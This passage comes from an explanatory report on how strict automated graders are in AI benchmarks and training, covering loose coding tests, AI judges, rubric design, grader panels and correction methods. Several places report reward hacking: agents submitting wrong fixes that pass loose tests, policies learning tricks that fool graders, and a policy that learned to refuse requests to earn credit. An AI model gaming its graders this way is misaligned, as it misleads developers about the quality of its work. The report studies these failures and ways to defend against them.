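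Agents that weren't asked to cheat submitted wrong fixes much less often. All the patches in this table had passed their tests.

| Source of patches | Patches checked | Wrong fixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-smith (training data) | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym (training data) | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces (training data) | 384 | 2.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (leaderboard) | 142 | 2.8% |
| DeepSWE (leaderboard) | 1,344 | 0.9% |

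These rates are far below METR's "roughly half" because Rajan's standard was much narrower. A patch generally counted as wrong only if it behaved differently from the reference on something the task required and model reviewers judged the difference a real fault. Ugly code didn't count as a fault. No person checked the verdicts, and three model reviews of the SWE-smith patches gave rates from 6.4% to 10.5%.

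The reviews also show why a grader shouldn't simply require an agent's patch to behave like the reference patch. In the SWE-smith data, 169 patches gave a different result from the reference on a case that the task described, but the first review judged 91 of the differences harmless. In 15 of those, the agent had followed the description more closely than the reference did.

### Tightening a loose test

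People usually fix a loose test by adding another. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write extra tests to catch the bad patches, then ran them on the reference patch. Of the tests that gave a clear result, 61.9% rejected the reference patch, so adding most of them would have led to failing correct patches instead of passing bad ones.

Rajan examined six of the failing tests and found an ordinary bug in each, such as a wrong import path or a check that contradicted the function's documentation, so high standards didn't cause the failures. The result is better evidence that models write faulty tests than that strict grading inevitably rejects good work.

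An AI judge that read the new tests missed many of these faults. When it decided that a test would block a bad patch, Rajan ran the test to find out. In 61 cases the result was clear:

| What the test did | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Accepted the reference patch and rejected the bad one | 31 |
| Rejected the reference patch | 14 |
| Accepted both | 16 |

In one run, the judge's verdicts implied that the new tests had repaired seven of eight loose tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. An earlier version of Rajan's paper relied on the judge and reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired, a figure that Gupta and Joshi repeat in their survey.

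Running each new test on both patches prevents this mistake. With that check, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. But the check can't detect a narrow test. A test that requires a function called `iso_date` accepts the reference patch, which has that function, and rejects most bad patches. The `get_annotation` test would pass the same check. To find such tests, a developer needs a second correct solution that differs from the reference, such as the patch that writes "3 April 2026".

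Replacing a benchmark doesn't necessarily help. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor to SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass. AI investigators and human engineers both looked for flaws. The investigators could explore each project's code, which helped them judge whether an agent could infer a missing requirement from nearby code. But they were less likely than the engineers to notice leniency. The engineers named tests that check too little as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the investigators.

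Broken tasks don't always lower scores. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, although only about 70% of its tasks were sound. They must therefore have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the benchmark, whether because the tests were loose or because the models guessed or remembered an unstated detail.

The benchmark's maintainers later repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, which took 404 hours of engineers' time. Rajan tested 100 tasks from the repaired version and still found 23 that accepted a bad patch.

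Some ways of tightening grading don't seem to hurt honest agents. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which protecting graders against known kinds of exploit cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing the agents' success on the tasks.

### AI graders on agents' work

Tests can't show whether a support agent handled a complaint well, so developers often use AI graders for this kind of work. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 17 models each act as the support agent in 500 simulated conversations. Five AI judges scored every transcript on the same rubric. To pass, a conversation had to end suitably, contain no invented actions and pass a set of automatic checks. It also had to score at least 4 out of 5 both for following the required workflow and for respecting the company's rules.

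The average pass rates below are calculated from the paper's figures for each agent.

| Judge | Mean score, workflow | Mean score, rules | Average pass rate | Pass rate of the best agent, GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.35 | 3.71 | 12.3% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5 | 2.42 | 4.03 | 14.3% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 4.37 | 18.1% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.72 | 4.11 | 25.6% | 50.2% |
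| Gemma-4-31B | 3.03 | 4.58 | 29.4% | 58.6% |

Of the five judges, Gemma-4-31B gave the highest average score on all five of the rubric's 1-to-5 scales and passed more than twice as many conversations as GPT-5.5. All the judges ranked the same three agents at the top, in the same order. A company choosing between those agents could have used any of the judges, but whether an agent reached a pass rate of at least 50% depended on the judge.

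No humans scored the conversations, so the study can't show which judge was right. Gemma-4-31B also played the customer in every conversation, which might have made its scoring more lenient, though nobody tested this.

Under the pass rule, small differences in scores led to large differences in verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave lower average scores than GPT-5.5 on three of the five scales but passed more of every agent's conversations. Its scores were more spread out, so more of them may have reached the required 4, and it was more lenient about the company's rules.

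The automatic checks alone were much easier to pass. They tested whether the agent had used the necessary tools, recovered from calls to unavailable tools and ended the conversation. Ministral-8B, a small model, passed them in 86.8% of conversations, but the judges passed it in only 10.8% on average.

Graders don't have to set a passing standard if they only compare two pieces of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in 44 occupations to choose between files made by a model and by a human professional. An AI grader trained to make the same comparisons agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. The AI grader agreed with the experts less on work by strong OpenAI models, perhaps because it was an OpenAI model itself. But a comparison can't show whether the better file is good enough to use.

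Detailed rubrics produce far more agreement. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 professional tasks, such as turning blueprints, maps or charts into a report. Each task has on average about 71 criteria that directly state the expected value or property. The grader, GPT-6 Luna, opens the finished files, looks at the pages and runs code to inspect things like spreadsheet formulas. It doesn't see the agent's input files or transcript.

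On 50 of these tasks, the grader agreed with human experts on 96.2% of verdicts, and the experts agreed with one another on 99.8%. The grader was slightly lenient. It wrongly passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts failed and wrongly failed 2.1% of those they passed, for a Youden's J of about 0.91. It wrongly passed work when a correct value appeared in the file but the agent had settled on a different answer, or when the content was right but lacked a required label. Its false fails came from insisting on exact wording or structure, and from reading the code of an interactive page without running it.

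The criteria probably explain much of the difference from *GDPval*, although the grader was also newer. An expert spent 3 to 8 hours on each task, which included writing a rubric that left little to interpret. A grader that can check whether a total is correct to the nearest dollar may still be poor at judging whether a report is persuasive. The comparison with experts also left out the less important criteria.

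### Credit for part of the work

Requiring a file to meet all 71 criteria would be extremely strict. If the grader wrongly fails 2.1% of met criteria and its errors are independent, a file that meets every criterion has only about a 22% chance of passing. Singh and colleagues therefore report the weighted share of criteria met.

Anthropic also recommends partial credit. In its example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. The difference helps a developer see what to fix. The customer has no refund in either case, so a company deciding whether to release the agent should count both as failures.

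Partial credit can still be harsh when the steps of a task depend on each other. In *MKA*, 29.5% of criteria depend on earlier ones, but the grader judges each criterion separately. If an agent misreads one measurement on a blueprint and then does every calculation correctly, it can lose credit for every result that depends on that measurement, even though an experienced colleague would probably count only one mistake.

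Developers also have to decide how many times an agent must succeed. Anthropic points out that an agent with a 75% chance of completing a task has only a 42% chance of completing it three times in a row. Requiring repeated success is much stricter, but sensible for an agent that deals with customers every day.

### Training agents on these verdicts

In their survey from October 2026, Gupta and Joshi found audits of the graders used for agents' work but no studies of how those graders' errors affect training. Two newer projects come closer. According to Rajan, a project called Arctic-SWE strengthened the tests in three collections of coding tasks and reported better results from training. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trained groups of cooperating agents, checked its training tasks before and during the run and made 305 fixes across 114 collections of code. Some tasks leaked the answer, and others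 had empty descriptions or lacked programs they needed. *Avalon-M1* describes the training run as the real test of its tasks, because by then increasingly capable agents were trying to maximize the reward. The number of fixes doesn't show how much they improved the agents.

For now, the best guide is the research on mathematics and short programs. If agents learn as the models in that research did, a task that rejects every reasonable solution mainly wastes computing time, and a lot of it when each attempt takes hours, while a task that accepts half a fix can teach the agent to stop halfway. Developers preparing tasks for training should then repair or remove the tasks that accept incomplete work first. Narrow tests can also do harm, because they may reward an agent for guessing or remembering what the original programmer did.

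## How can a grader's strictness be set and checked?

How strict a grader should be depends on what its scores are for. To rank systems, a grader mostly needs to apply the same standard to all of them, however strict that standard is. For pass-or-fail decisions, it needs to set the passing threshold at the right level. When its scores are used as a training reward, it should avoid, as far as possible, false passes that a policy can learn to trigger.

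In their Autorubric paper, Rao and Callison-Burch had two graders score three research systems against 931 expert-written criteria.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Both graders ranked the systems in the same order, but a company that requires a score of at least 0.65 would accept one system under Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two under Gemini 3 Flash. The ranking wasn't entirely certain either, because the gap between the top two systems under Gemini 3 Flash, the more lenient grader, was small enough that it could be due to chance.

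### Choosing a pass mark

Suppose a grader rates answers from 1 to 5, and experts have labeled 100 of them as good or bad.

| Rating | Good answers | Bad answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 26 | 2 |
| 4 | 14 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 18 |

The best pass mark depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. The last two columns below count the less serious mistake as 1 and the more serious one as 5.

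| Lowest rating that passes | False passes | False fails | Cost if false passes are worse | Cost if false fails are worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 32 | 0 | 160 | 32 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 | 81 | **21** |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 45 | 57 |
| 5 | 2 | 24 | **34** | 122 |

A hospital that considers a false pass five times as bad as a false fail should pass only answers rated 5, while a teacher who considers a false fail five times as bad as a false pass should pass everything rated 3 or higher. In general, a rating should pass if the ratio of good to bad answers at that rating is higher than the harm of a false pass divided by the harm of a false fail. At rating 4, the ratio of good to bad answers is 14 to 5, or 2.8, which is below the hospital's threshold of 5 but above the teacher's threshold of 0.2.

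The hospital's choice of pass mark rests on just 19 answers rated 4. If two of them had been bad instead of five, the hospital should have passed answers rated 4 too. The labeled answers also need the same mix of good and bad as the real ones. If 90% of real answers are good, the ratio of good to bad answers at every rating is nine times higher than in the labeled set, and the hospital's best pass mark drops to 3.

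Matching the average human score, a common shortcut, ignores how much harm each kind of mistake does. Sunkavalli used 100 human-marked essays to correct the offset between human scores and those of Nova Lite, one of the severe essay graders. At the 600-point pass mark, false fails fell from 56% to 10% of all essays, while false passes rose from 1% to 16%. Total mistakes fell by more than half. But if a false pass is five times as harmful as a false fail and is weighted accordingly, the correction raises the weighted total of mistakes from 61 to 90 per 100 essays.

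Most of the benefit of such a correction comes from the first 10 human-marked essays. Across all the graders, the typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The remaining error is mostly disagreement about individual essays. Sunkavalli concludes that none of these graders should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted, even after correction.

In training, the harm from a false pass depends on whether the policy learns to trigger it, so a developer can't choose a training grader from a table of how harmful each type of error is alone.

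### Adjusting the grader

A grader that returns only yes or no has no pass mark to adjust, so the developer has to change its instructions or the model. Stricter wording usually makes verdicts stricter, and longer prompts can too, but the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

More elaborate set-ups don't necessarily help. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five:

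- a single rubric for the whole answer
- metaprompting, in which a model first refines the rubric
- a list of items to look for
- criteria decomposition, which breaks the rubric into smaller criteria
- DSPy, software that searches for a better prompt automatically

They tested these methods with five models on argumentative essays, two sets of biology tasks and HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. The single rubric did best, bringing scores 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale closer to the experts' than baseline graders did. Metaprompting and DSPy often added noise or fitted the prompt too closely to synthetic examples. Decomposition consistently did worse than simpler methods, and the list of items helped, if at all, only with small models or long lists.

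This is good evidence against adding complexity by default, but weaker evidence about strictness, because the comparison measured how far scores were from the experts', regardless of whether they were too high or too low. The graders also gave scores on a scale, so the result may not apply to rubrics with twenty yes-or-no criteria. Dev and colleagues advise developers to check a grader against experts in their own field before using it.

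Scoring parts separately can still reduce the halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every mark. When Sunkavalli asked for each of the five essay marks in a separate request, the effect fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of six graders improved. This makes the separate marks more informative for a student but doesn't make the total more accurate.

There is little evidence that borderline examples help show a grader where the bar is. Rao and Callison-Burch gave a grader five marked examples of students' chemistry answers, and its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 verdicts. With the examples, 54 wrong verdicts became right and 32 right ones became wrong. They balanced the examples between met and unmet criteria but didn't look for borderline cases, so borderline examples might do better or worse.

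Reference answers help at least with writing the rubric. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubric writer had reference answers and 32.0 when it didn't. Showing the reference to the grader is a separate step and carries a risk, because references can contain errors. About 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, contain errors. A grader that relies on a wrong reference will fail correct answers and pass answers with the same error.

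Switching the grader to another model can change the balance of errors more than changing the prompt does. A larger model costs more, though, and a more accurate grader doesn't always produce a much better policy. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a checker that was far more accurate than a rule-based one improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In another, training with graders that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with graders that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

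A developer can also train the grader to resist known tricks. In one set of ten training runs, this cut the average number of false passes from 655 to 42. Across two datasets, it prevented all eight collapses that false passes had caused. But a new search found other tricks that fooled the retrained graders 9 to 31% of the time.

Whatever the developer changes, they need to measure the effect on each criterion separately. Autorubric compares verdicts with human or reference labels for each criterion and reports how far off the total score is. When Gemini 3 Flash graded 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, it ranked them well but scored them 0.17 too high on a 0-to-1 scale. It recognized 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. An overall figure would hide its weakness at spotting overlong replies, which matters a great deal in training, where policies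 tend to write increasingly long answers.

Autorubric also lets a grader answer that it can't assess a criterion. The developer then decides whether to leave that criterion out, give partial credit or count it as unmet. This choice also affects strictness and is easy to overlook.

### Panels as a strictness setting

A developer can make a panel of graders stricter or more lenient by changing the voting rule. Suppose each of three graders wrongly passes 10% of unmet criteria and wrongly fails 3% of met ones, and their errors are independent. If a criterion passes only when all three say yes, a false pass requires three mistakes, so the false-pass rate falls to 0.1³, or 0.1%. But one wrong no is enough for a false fail, so the false-fail rate rises to 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7%.

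The last two columns of this table show the results if the three graders act like one grader in 40% of cases and independently in the rest, instead of independently in every case.

| Votes needed to credit a criterion | False passes, independent | False fails, independent | False passes, correlated | False fails, correlated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single grader | 10% | 3% | 10% | 3% |
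| All three | 0.1% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| At least two | 2.8% | 0.3% | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| At least one | 27.1% | under 0.01% | 20.3% | 1.2% |

If graders make errors independently, a majority vote reduces both false passes and false fails, and requiring a unanimous pass nearly eliminates false passes. But when their errors are correlated, a unanimous vote lets through about 40 times as many false passes as we would expect if they were independent. For negative criteria, which describe faults in the work, requiring three votes to find a fault makes the panel more lenient.

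The 40% isn't arbitrary. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the study behind the "two votes" finding mentioned earlier, found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models from seven companies. The models had to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their verdicts on 1,000 items with the majority label from 100 people per item, then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

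$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of graders and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine graders with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more graders at the same correlation can't raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent graders with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with the 0.02% predicted for independent graders. The best single model did about as well as the panel on this dataset and better on two others, though a developer would need labeled data to know which model is best.

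Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Errors were almost as correlated across companies (0.39) as within them (0.44), and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar. Weighting votes by accuracy didn't help much either.

Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because people disagreed about many of the items, but that can't explain the whole result. The panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a test with definite answers. Kohli didn't test rubric grading, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

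Requiring unanimity is still attractive for a training reward if the policy already succeeds fairly often, since a trick that works on only one grader then earns no credit. The developer can save money by running the second grader only on criteria that the first has credited. TinyV instead rechecks only rejections, which makes grading more lenient and adds about 6% to the time for each training step. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers haven't yet tested the vote-combining methods in their survey as training rewards. A policy might learn tricks that work on every grader, and the graders' correlated errors suggest that such tricks exist.

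### Dropping criteria at random

Another approach keeps the same grader but makes its mistakes a less reliable source of reward. Rubric Dropout (Yang et al., August 2026) ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step. It drops the same criteria for every answer in a group, so their scores remain comparable.

They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to separate test questions without affecting the reward. These are Claude Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

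| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late average | Science, best | Science, late average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly limits how much a policy worsens late in training, but doesn't prevent the decline. In science, scores fell 16.4 points from their peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 without it. In medicine, the best scores barely differ with and without dropout, so a developer who stops training at the right moment, perhaps by tracking the self-internalization gap, would gain little from it. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

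It isn't obvious why this works at all, because dropout removes deserved credit as often as undeserved credit. If each criterion drops out with probability $f$, an answer's expected lead over its group shrinks by the factor $1-f$, whatever the lead consists of. What changes is the noise:

$$\text{variance of the lead} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_k$ is the answer's verdict on it minus the group's average verdict. Suppose $f$ is 0.5 and an answer leads by five points. The lead's standard deviation is about 2.5 points if the lead comes from one five-point criterion that no other answer meets, and about 1.1 if it comes from five one-point criteria. A trick that satisfies one heavy criterion therefore gives a noisier signal than a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

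Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, such as "well-organized" and "has a clear structure". If ordinary dropout removes each criterion half the time, it removes both only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the same trick still earns credit. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together. It beat ordinary dropout in both fields at all three model sizes.

The weak grader still credited a lot of bad work. With 50% dropout, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected fell from 40% to 37% in medicine and from 37% to 30% in science.

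### Rubrics that are harder to satisfy

A lenient rubric can give full marks to several answers of different quality. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that mistakes in scoring the best answers matter most. When training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor for an answer that scores 1.0 is about 148 times the factor for one that scores 0.5, so wrongly ranking two poor answers hardly matters by comparison.

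They therefore gave GPT-4.1 two very good answers to the same question and had it write criteria that separate them. In one medical example, two answers tied until it added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer mentioned. Repeating this with four pairs raised the rubric's accuracy on pairs of strong answers from 40.3% to 49.2%. (A tie counted as wrong, which is why these figures are so low.)

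Training with the better rubrics also produced better policies. In health, the HealthBench score rose from 0.300 with the original rubrics to 0.351 with rubrics refined on four varied pairs of strong answers. Refining on pairs of merely good answers didn't help, and the score was 0.291. Performance still declined in longer runs, but later.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, for finding false passes before training starts. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a second model confirms the defect, a third rewrites the rubric so that the answer loses credit. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

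In one of their examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original rubric checks only the name. In the other, a criterion asks for a definition of convergence without specifying what the definition must contain, so a wrong definition passes. The repair adds a missing criterion in the first case and makes an existing one explicit in the second.

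To test the rubrics, the researchers checked how often each one gave the better of two answers a higher score.

| How a model wrote the rubric | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Directly from the question | 70.1% |
| Guessing defects, without writing a bad answer | 71.7% |
| Writing answers that meet the rubric, without deliberate defects | 72.8% |
| *Chasing the Tail* method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

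The rubrics hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria, not more of them. RubricArmor also gave the best training results in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some of the gains were small. For example, on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, Qwen3-4B's length-adjusted win rate was 42.4% with RubricArmor and 41.7% with directly written rubrics.

The attack step looks only for bad answers that pass, and no other step looks for good answers that the new wording would fail, although a rubric that failed many of them would do worse on the accuracy test. When the researchers repaired rubrics based on guessed defects, accuracy on difficult chat questions dropped from 74.7% to 69.1%, probably because the changes penalized good answers. A developer could check for this by keeping a few unusual but correct answers and rejecting any revision that fails them.

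RubricArmor can't account in advance for everything a policy will learn. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) instead updates the rubrics during training. At each step, a model compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version and turns any important differences into new criteria. Eight comparisons per question produce about eight criteria. Some target gaming directly, such as one requiring answers to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

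Qwen2.5-7B reached a win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval with fixed human-written rubrics and 55.0% with updated rubrics. After adjusting for answer length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers may explain much of the unadjusted gain. On held-out questions with fixed human rubrics, the score rose from 61.0 to 63.2.

Updating the rubric also makes the training score harder to interpret, because scores at steps 100 and 300 come from different rubrics. If the model writing the new criteria is biased toward a bad habit, it can add a criterion that rewards that habit. Rezaei and colleagues show that adding missing criteria brings training closer to the true goal, but only if those criteria are part of that goal.

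### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a grader's false-pass rate $a$ and false-fail rate $b$, a formula can undo their average effect on the reward $r$:

$$\hat r = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

If a grader passes 10% of bad answers and fails 3% of good ones, the correction changes the reward for a pass to 1.03 and for a fail to −0.11. Over many verdicts, good answers average 1 and bad ones 0. The correction divides by Youden's J, which is 1 minus the two error rates, so a poor grader makes the corrected reward very noisy. With error rates of 50% and 30%, a pass is worth 2.5 and a fail −2.5. GRPO's normalization would cancel the correction, so the developer has to apply it after normalizing.

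Gupta and Joshi describe a second version that needs only the false-fail rate. The developer estimates this rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small model for review. This version raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats. With the real errors of a rule-based checker, corrections added only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

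The corrections assume that every good answer has the same chance of a false fail and every bad answer the same chance of a false pass. When researchers used the model's own typical mistakes as reference answers, the second version failed even when given the true error rates. Nobody has tested either version against a false pass that the policy can exploit. The corrections are therefore best suited to checkers with stable, well-understood errors, and an AI grader with a vague rubric is rarely one of these.

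### Checks over time

Error rates measured before training soon go out of date, so developers need to measure them on the policy's current answers. They also need to check the criteria the grader rejected as well as those it credited. For example, if a grader credits 700 of 1,000 criteria, experts might review 100 of the credited ones and find 10 mistakes, then review 100 of the rejected ones and find 5.

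| | Actually met | Actually unmet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credited (700) | 630 | 70 |
| Rejected (300) | 15 | 285 |

Only 10% of the credit is undeserved, but the false-pass rate is 70 out of 355, or about 20%. The false-fail rate is 15 out of 645, or about 2%. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both rates at the start and end of training, along with tests designed to fool the grader.

Experts can't review answers every few training steps, so a second grader whose scores don't feed into the reward has to check them between expert reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so Yang and colleagues used it only for periodic checks. They watched for its scores to fall while the training score rose. A grader that is consistently too lenient or too strict can't cause that pattern, because its bias would shift the whole curve. But this check misses tricks that fool both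 graders, as it did with the policy that learned to refuse requests, so someone should also read a sample of the answers.

Using the better grader for only part of the reward helps less than expected. In the arithmetic experiments with planted errors, when exact grading was used on every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued still improved, but later. Preventing a collapse required exact grading on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

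Graders also change when their provider updates them. The provider can reassign some model names to a new version, so a developer should request a specific version where possible. Even a specific version can become unavailable, as one of Sunkavalli's graders did partway through the study. If a school had switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms, its students' scores would have fallen by 133 points without any change in their writing. Recalibrating each version on 100 human-marked essays reduced this false decline to almost nothing on average, although a single recalibration could still be off by about 13 points.

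A small fixed test set can catch such a change before it affects anyone. Sunkavalli compared two versions' scores on the same 20 essays and found that this would detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a shift of only 19 points, took about 100 essays. Tracking agreement with human marks also worked for a large shift, but it took more essays and didn't show whether the grader had become stricter or more lenient. During training, a developer also needs to check new answers from the policy, because a fixed set can't include tricks the policy learns later.
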